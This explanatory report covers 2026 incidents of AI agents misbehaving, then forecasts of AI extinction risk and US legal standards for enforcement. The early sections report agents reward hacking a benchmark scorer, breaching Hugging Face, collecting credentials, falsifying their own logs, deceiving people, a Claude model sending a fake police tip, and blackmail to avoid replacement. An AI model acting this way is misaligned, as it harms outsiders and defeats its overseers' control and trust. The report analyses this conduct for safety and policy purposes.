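The 27 June entry is the most awkward for OpenAI, which says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. By then, its on-call staff had known for more than a week. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company was already monitoring many training runs and most internal coding work this way, but not these tests.

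### Why the agents did it

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to fool the program that scored the test. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

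Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercise. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to reject flags obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier.

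Of the 533 agents active on the board before and during the attack, more than 90 percent joined in, though they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. That figure overstates how willing the models were in general, because these agents had already spent at least four hours on a board devoted largely to cheating and were among tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Some agents refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical."

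OpenAI names four patterns behind the behaviour: reward hacking (earning a reward in an unintended way), persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It also found that one of the main model's training runs reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run. The agents kept pursuing a passing score even as their methods and surroundings changed, despite instructions to use only the specified flaw. This is fairly good evidence that training can give a system a goal its makers did not intend, though pursuing a passing score is very different from trying to get rid of humanity.

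METR's findings also have limits. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, although the same model ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which a defender of the extinction argument would most want to know.

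### Unauthorised action by Claude models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The report also says that a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

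To test whether Claude attacked only because it believed the target was a dummy, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. That is about one run in five, which is too many to dismiss as a fluke, although the test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

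On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was significantly less severe than the earlier hacking.

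The case that drew most of the attention occurred on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected webpages, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It reached a website that collects information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and sent the police a fabricated tip, posing as someone who might know about the case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. Incident-reporting laws aim to prevent such delays. The false tip is weak evidence of extinction risk because nothing suggests a hostile aim, but it is more useful for legal purposes because it involves a known company, a date and a public body that objected.

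Later tests were more reassuring. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. With simple precautions, such as telling the model the sandbox's rules, models reached outside up to 96 percent less often.

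### Deception

Liu and Gold reported for CNN that in AISI's test, Mythos 5 used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. AISI also reported that models had pressured a human approver while carrying out an unsanctioned task, which it had not seen before.

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack worked on falsifying the record of their own actions. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in this, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, all apparently small trials. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not a person, but the faked entries could also have misled METR's investigators, who had to rely on the same transcripts.

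In 2026, Anthropic published case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, including cases of agents altering records and hiding a change to computer code. However, Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four hacking incidents.

The deception in these cases mostly served a task the model was already working on. The extinction argument depends on a model hiding a long-term plan from its developers, and none of these cases shows that. A defender of the argument can reply that a well-hidden plan would leave no evidence, but that reply makes the argument untestable again.

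### Resistance to correction

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 test in which Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals. The Jerusalem Post reported that the model resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96 percent of scenarios. In one run, after reading emails suggesting that it would be shut down, it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

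Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and said it had fully removed the behaviour from newer models. The Alignment Science Blog more cautiously reports "substantial progress" on the original blackmail tests. Both accounts support Barnett and colleagues' prediction that developers would find such failures in weak systems and fix them. But success on a well-known test doesn't establish that a model would accept replacement in situations its training didn't cover.

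The July agents provide mixed evidence. They restored their message board and internet access within days of OpenAI's repairs, and some began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group but did not help with their own tasks. This fits the prediction that systems with almost any goal will seek resources. The evidence is weaker for the related prediction that such systems will try to stay in operation. METR found agents volunteering for experiments likely to ruin their own runs so that others could learn how to cheat. After Hugging Face shut the agents out, one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

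### Dangerous capability

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This is evidence of a catastrophic risk from misuse, which would exist even if the model always did exactly what its user asked.

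The evidence on self-improvement was weaker as of September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model was far from replacing the company's scientists and engineers, and AI had not doubled the pace of development for a sustained period.

AI systems' ability to hack is no longer in much doubt. The July agents found previously unknown flaws and used them to break into a working company. This comes close to meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's best crux, which included an ability to avoid shutdown. The agents escaped their sandboxes but did not have to survive a determined attempt to shut them down, because nobody at OpenAI made one until 19 July.

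### Tests that a model may recognise

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use, which makes the result harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that this evaluation awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates whether this improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

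Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if unsafe models can recognise the test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and a safe model passes the test 95 percent of the time. If an unsafe model passes 30 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50 to 76 percent. If an unsafe model usually recognises the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 51 percent.

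Reassuring results therefore lose much of their value, and alarming ones lose some too, because a model may do things in what it believes is a test that it would not do in a real situation. The premises remain testable, but testers also have to measure the model's suspicion that it is being tested, for instance by comparing runs where that suspicion appears with runs where it doesn't. The fall in misconduct among recent Claude models is encouraging, but its weight as evidence will remain uncertain until someone does this for the weakened-sandbox tests.

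### Whether these are ordinary security failures

Many security specialists would describe the same events without mentioning goals or precursors. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, calls the Hugging Face break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and thinks long-established security practices still decide the outcome. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the Claude incidents to the configuration error, not to a model deciding to break out.

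Good evidence supports this reading. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the July events an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents all at once. In a summary published the same day, it calls them a "warning shot". Both descriptions can be right, but the first suggests that better engineering would have been enough to prevent the events.

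Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they kept looking for a way. One of the July agents recorded that an action was "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on, which ordinary faulty software does not do. A configuration error also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 continued its attack when the transcript made the danger clearer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the company's incidents to problems with both operational security and alignment, which seems the most accurate account. The pattern also extends beyond two companies. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI developers.

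The security reading may be more useful to a regulator. Someone who accepts all of it can still ask, without any theory of machine motives, why OpenAI let a test continue after its staff had found the message board. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. A lawsuit filed in November also relies on incidents of this kind.

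### From precursor to catastrophe

These events involved existing systems, and they confirm parts of the extinction argument that critics once called speculation. Developers failed to specify exactly what they wanted, and agents took resources nobody had given them. The final step, in which a far more capable system defeats every attempt to regain control, remains untested. In July, people regained control by ordinary means. Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, and OpenAI stopped the tests and locked the main model away.

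After the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment only slightly, from "very low" to "low". The company has more data than most outsiders, but also a commercial interest in a low rating. Its *Risk Report* (2026) divides the reasoning into eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The report acknowledges that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes. Critics can challenge each claim separately, which makes the estimate easier to examine than a bare probability of doom.

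How much the incidents should change anyone else's view depends on what that person expected. They are strong evidence against the view that AI systems never attack outsiders unless someone tells them to. They do much less to settle the dispute between Barnett and colleagues and Yudkowsky and Soares, because both positions are compatible with serious failures at this stage. It would be more informative to know whether the failures return in stronger models after developers have fixed them. OpenAI's first fix lasted about three days, and Anthropic has measured its improvement on tests that its models may recognise.

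## Whether the probability estimates can be relied on

The incidents of 2026 gave people a reason to revise their estimates of extinction risk, but no way to check their original estimates. In a 2024 essay on their website AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not act on any such estimates.

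Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with how governments use forecasts of extinction, and don't object to researchers making them or companies using them privately. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a reason, and an unexplained number isn't enough. If a regulator banned a company from releasing a publicly downloadable model, citing a 10 percent chance that AI will end humanity, the company could fairly ask where the 10 percent came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to answer, and that none of them works for AI.

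### Three kinds of estimate

An *inductive* estimate comes from past cases. Car insurers, for example, look at accidents among similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on superforecasters, argues that even unprecedented events usually belong to some reference class. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will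 lose control of it.

A forecaster makes a *deductive* estimate by reasoning from a model of how the world works. Asteroid researchers combine deduction with induction. They have records of thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to sizes nobody has observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. They can therefore put a defensible probability on a catastrophe that has no precedent in human history.

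Nobody has an equivalent for AI. Some researchers have estimated when AI might match human abilities by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. This method is much less reliable than the physics of impacts, and it doesn't address whether people could control such an AI. The break-in at Hugging Face may be comparable to a small meteorite, but nobody knows whether a curve connects it to extinction, or what that curve would look like.

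The remaining estimates are *subjective* and rest on the forecaster's judgment. Breaking that judgment into stages makes it look deductive but doesn't make it much more reliable. In a comment on AI as Normal Technology, for example, one reader gave a 95 percent chance that people develop human-level AI this century, 65 percent that they build powerful agents before alignment becomes easy, 20 percent that alignment then fails, 50 percent that the resulting systems are able to take over, and 15 percent that no well-behaved AI stops them. The product is about 0.9 percent. Yet the same reader had suggested an overall risk of about 1 in 10,000, roughly ninety times lower, partly out of a general distrust of apocalyptic predictions. Changing the last three figures to 40, 70 and 40 percent, none of which is outlandish, raises the product to 7 percent. The four-stage formula of Cappelen and colleagues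 is just as sensitive to its inputs.

### What a track record can show

People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a judgment but has usually been right. To measure a forecaster's record, researchers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gives an 80 percent chance of rain scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The same forecast scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. On both measures, scores closer to zero are better.

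Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how little these scores reveal about rare events. In it, the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always reports the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, except that G reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. G therefore overestimates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

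The two differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's average advantage works out at about ε/4 under the logarithmic score and ε²/3 under the Brier score. Over all events, the advantage is smaller by another factor of ε:

Logarithmic score: ε²/4 = 0.000025

Brier score: ε³/3 = 0.00000033

Luck can easily hide advantages this small. The variance of a single score is about 0.1 under either rule, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). The advantage stands out only if it is larger than this, so N has to exceed 0.1 divided by the square of the advantage. Since the advantage scales as ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶ respectively. With a floor of 1 percent, that is on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the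 logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

These totals apply when F and G forecast different sets of events. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical 99 percent of the time and most of the luck cancels out. The number of questions needed then falls to roughly 100,000 under both rules, or to about a thousand if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1 percent. A simpler check, seeing whether any of the events happen, needs fewer still. If a forecaster correctly gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events, the probability that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

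Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call overestimates of rare risks "empirically undetectable". But they are right that nobody has shown such a record for anything like AI extinction, and a good record on other questions, such as elections, might not carry over.

They also suspect that the scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high. More precisely, they explain in a footnote, the rule rewards reporting the mean of one's range of estimates. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 2 percent should report about 1 percent. This is less of a distortion than it seems, because the mean is also the right figure for cost-benefit analysis.

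### The 2022 tournament

The most elaborate attempt to improve the estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers paid for other things, including persuasive arguments and accurate guesses about what other participants would say.

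The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Opinions also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the groups. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. When the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median rose only to 1 percent, so their doubts weren't mainly about whether it was coming.

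Critics can find fault with both groups. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, met no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. A few months before ChatGPT came out, many of the superforecasters he argued with thought recent progress in AI was hype.

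The wording of a question may matter more than either problem. In a separate survey of the public, asking for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in X") instead of a percentage lowered the estimates by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among people used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect could explain the whole difference between 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

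Waiting until 2100 would not settle which group was right. Someone who gives each median 50 percent credence now and then sees humanity survive would raise their credence in the superforecasters' median to only 50.7 percent.

### What the follow-up found

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the organisers scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given a 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. Both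 groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate all new technology.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

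Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, and that result matters most for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who trusts these estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. The follow-up gives little support for that preference, since the superforecasters did no better overall and did worse on AI. It doesn't support the experts' 3 percent either, because someone could underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

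There is little evidence about longer-range forecasts. *Long range subjective probability* recounts that Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found that accuracy fell as events became more distant, but did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years was futile. The next large group of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030, and the answers may show whether people who forecast well over eight years differ in how much they worry about extinction.

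### Forecasts made and scored in 2026

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

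Some forecasts of AI progress have been too low, but others have been accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the best model's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its authors, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that to about 75 percent.

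People can learn from errors like these because the answers arrive within a year or two, but estimates of extinction risk never get this kind of correction. Todd, for example, noticed that AI had stayed on a faster trend since 2024, corrected for it, and forecast more accurately afterwards. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found that within nine months experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact on society, the superforecasters by more.

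Surveys in 2026 also estimated the largest risks. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked a standing panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 people who were about to attend a meeting on existential risk. The surveys asked different questions, which explains why their medians seem to conflict.

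| Who answered | When | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Expert panel, assuming slow AI progress | Mid-2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | 2% |
| Expert panel, assuming rapid AI progress | Mid-2026 | The same | 10% |
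| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 25% |

Quoting the last row as the probability that AI will kill everyone misrepresents it. One respondent put the probability of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The organisers also acknowledge that most people who attend such a meeting have already decided that the risk is worth devoting their careers to. Even so, individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

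AI forecasters can't settle the matter yet. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of professionals led a team of AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. But Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the benchmark had scored only short-range questions so far. The company has a commercial reason to say so, but the objection is sound, because an excellent record on next month's news doesn't show that a system can forecast existential risk.

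### How expected value magnifies an error

A shaky probability does the most damage once somebody multiplies it by a very large loss. The *expected value* of an outcome is its size times its probability. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

1% × 8 billion = 80 million

0.01% × 8 billion = 800,000

Spread over the years to 2100, the first figure comes to more than a million deaths a year and the second to about 11,000. A government that believed the first could justify stopping AI development, while one that believed the second would have to weigh AI against many ordinary public health programmes. Converting a probability into a number of deaths makes it sound weightier but adds no evidence, so if the probability is a hundred times too high, the number of deaths is too.

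People are also bad at judging small probabilities by feel. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the probability of doom at only 15 percent. They would use the word "optimist" only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

Some writers count the people who would never be born if humanity died out, which can make the loss almost unlimited. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because the possible reward is infinite. Once the stakes are infinite, a probability of one in a billion leads to the same decision as a probability of one half, so evidence about the probability stops mattering. A legislature can't make decisions this way, because every imaginable catastrophe would justify emergency powers,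 including any catastrophe those powers might cause.

The comparison to Pascal's wager applies only to arguments that need enormous stakes to make up for a tiny probability. A reader of AI as Normal Technology pointed out that Yudkowsky thinks the probability is high, so he doesn't need the wager. The same reader noted that nobody would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure in a critical part of a nuclear power plant, and that reasoning is ordinary engineering. Multiplying a 1 percent chance by the eight billion people now alive is ordinary too, but the 1 percent estimate is the weak point in the calculation.

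Policymakers also need to know how much a given law would reduce the risk, and none of these surveys provides that number. Another reader used asteroids to explain the difficulty. If people were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect them. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by estimating the risk if nobody acted. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A participant's estimate of 3 percent therefore includes an unstated guess about how well companies and governments will respond.

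### Acting without a reliable number

Governments often act on beliefs that nobody can verify in advance. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, cite raising the minimum wage, reducing nuclear stockpiles and making a trade deal with China. Each of these is unique in some way, and philosophers and economists have long disputed whether unique events have probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that they do, but object that the estimates for AI extinction are much worse than those for other policies, which is hard to deny. A government that raises the minimum wage can watch what happens to employment and change course.

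It doesn't follow that a government can do without a number. Suppose that a law costs as much as C lives are worth and removes a fraction r of a risk to eight billion people. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the law is worth passing if the probability p of extinction satisfies

p > C / (r × 8 billion)

Anyone who rejects the law on these grounds is implying that p is lower than this, or that the law wouldn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor take such a position themselves when they write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". Several readers reasonably asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor leave the answer to a later essay.

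Their view of the burden of proof is a better defence. They hold that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify the restriction, so an estimate that is too high matters more than one that is too low. That principle is reasonable for a ban, but it has less force against a duty to report accidents, which restricts freedom very little. It also doesn't settle what a legislature should do when inaction would put people at risk too. Another reader imagined reliable but vague news that aliens would arrive in twenty years. Governments would have no reference class or theory from which to estimate the risk, yet hardly anyone would conclude that they should do nothing.

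The inequality also shows why a legislature may need much less than a precise estimate. Suppose a law making companies publish safety plans costs as much as 100 lives are worth and removes 1 percent of the risk. Both figures are invented, as are those for the halt below. The law is worth passing if the risk is above about 1 in 800,000. The great majority of the tournament's participants put it higher than that, although seven answered zero. For a measure this cheap, it is enough to know that the risk is "not negligible", and the dispute over whether it is 0.38 percent or 3 percent doesn't matter.

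If a long halt to AI development did as much harm as 20 million deaths, through delayed medicines and lost income, and removed half the risk, the threshold would be 0.5 percent, which lies between the two medians. The halt would be justified on the AI experts' figure but not on the superforecasters', and nobody has a good way to choose between them. An extinction estimate can therefore help to support a duty that imposes little burden, but not a measure that is justified only if the estimate is right to within a factor of ten.

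Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they prefer forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects to forecasts of extinction. Forecasts of smaller disasters are also useful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. The panel most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error in critical infrastructure, and both have long accident records that the forecasts can be compared with.

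## What an enforcement case has to prove

A legislature can act on a danger that it can't measure well, but an enforcer has to prove particular facts about a particular company. In most civil cases, the enforcer needs six things:

1. a duty already in force
2. a named party who owes it
3. conduct that breaches it
4. an injury, or a likely one
5. a causal link between the conduct and the injury
6. a remedy that a court has the power to order

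Some laws don't require the fourth and fifth. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law, requires online platforms to have a process for people to request the removal of intimate images, real or fake, shared without their consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement. The FTC (2026) announced in May that enforcement had begun. It then warned 12 companies with "nudify" tools that they seemed to have no such process and risked penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. To win a case, the FTC would have to prove that a company had no such process, but not that anyone's image had stayed online.

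How sure a judge must be is separate from how probable the harm must be. In US civil cases, the claimant normally has to show that each fact is more likely true than not. An inspector might prove almost beyond doubt that a boiler has a 5 percent chance of exploding this year. Whether 5 percent is enough depends on the law the inspector is enforcing.

### What "likely" means in the FTC Act

Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, probably imposes the broadest federal duty that AI companies already have. Under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". The injury must also be one that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The word "likely" extends the test to future harm, and a dispute over a small medical laboratory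 shows how far.

A billing manager at the laboratory, LabMD, installed a file-sharing program to download music. This let strangers copy a file containing the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a security company, found the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and, when LabMD declined, reported the leak to the FTC. Nobody could show that any other outsider had downloaded the file or that any patient had suffered identity theft.

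The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case. The judge found that the agency's staff had not adequately assessed the probability of a future breach, which left their claim too speculative, Inside Privacy reports. In 2016 the commissioners reversed the decision. They held that a "significant risk" was enough, and they didn't require precise figures. In a passage Inside Privacy quotes, they said a practice could be unfair even if injury was unlikely, provided the injury would be large.

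An extinction claim might succeed on that reading. Suppose, for illustration, that one company's next model adds 0.01 percentage points to the probability of extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 800,000 expected deaths. Such a harm would be hard to outweigh with benefits to consumers, but the FTC's staff would still have to defend their estimate of the added probability.

Later that year, in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order while LabMD appealed. The judges took "likely" to mean probable or reasonably expected, and refused to extend it to "something that has a low likelihood". They also cited the FTC's 1980 policy statement, which excludes merely speculative harms and, ordinarily, emotional ones. Dread of AI would therefore not count as the injury. Under the court's reading of "likely",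 neither the tournament experts' 3 percent estimate of extinction nor even one somewhat above Hubinger's 10 percent would be enough.

The 2016 ruling was provisional, and the same court ended the case in 2018 by striking down the FTC's order as too vague, without settling what "likely" means. But in 2016 the judges were still prepared to defer to any reasonable reading by the agency. The Supreme Court abolished that kind of deference in 2024, so to revive its broad reading, the FTC would now have to convince a court that it is the best one.

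The FTC had relied on an earlier case about tractors, International Harvester. According to Alston & Bird, the commissioners in that case found a serious risk of death or injury at an accident rate below 0.001 percent. That rate is low for any one machine, but at one accident per 100,000 machines, a million machines produce about ten accidents, and somebody is almost certain to get hurt. Large numbers can't make a low-probability extinction likely in the same way, because extinction can happen only once.

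Unauthorised actions by AI agents are much more like the tractors. Anthropic found four intrusions, roughly one in every 120 million transcripts, yet they affected outsiders' systems. A company that runs agents on that scale can expect even rare misconduct to happen.

### Standing and injunctions

An agency doesn't need to have been harmed itself to enforce its own statute. LabMD argued that the FTC had to show an actual injury. According to JD Supra, the commissioners replied that "Standing has no application here" and that they could act preemptively.

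Private plaintiffs in federal court need standing. They must have an injury that is concrete, personal to them, and either actual or imminent. They must also trace the injury to the defendant, and a court must be able to remedy it. Extinction would be a concrete injury and would affect the plaintiff personally, but it's hard to show that it is imminent.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and others feared that the US government would intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" to give plaintiffs standing, and found that theirs depended on a chain of five uncertain events. The extinction argument that Swoboda and colleagues set out also has five steps, and nobody has tested the last. The Court also held that the money the plaintiffs had spent protecting themselves didn't give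 them standing, so spending money on protection against AI doesn't give a person standing.

The Court sometimes accepts a "substantial risk" instead of near certainty, without specifying a probability. It is stricter about damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Court allowed damages for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses, but not for the rest, whose files had stayed in the bureau's computers. It added that people facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something.

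Standing only lets a plaintiff ask for the injunction. To get a preliminary one, which applies while the case is under way, the plaintiff usually has to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships is in its favour, and that the injunction does not conflict with the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar because it could injure whales. Lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm as enough, but the Supreme Court ruled that the harm must be likely.

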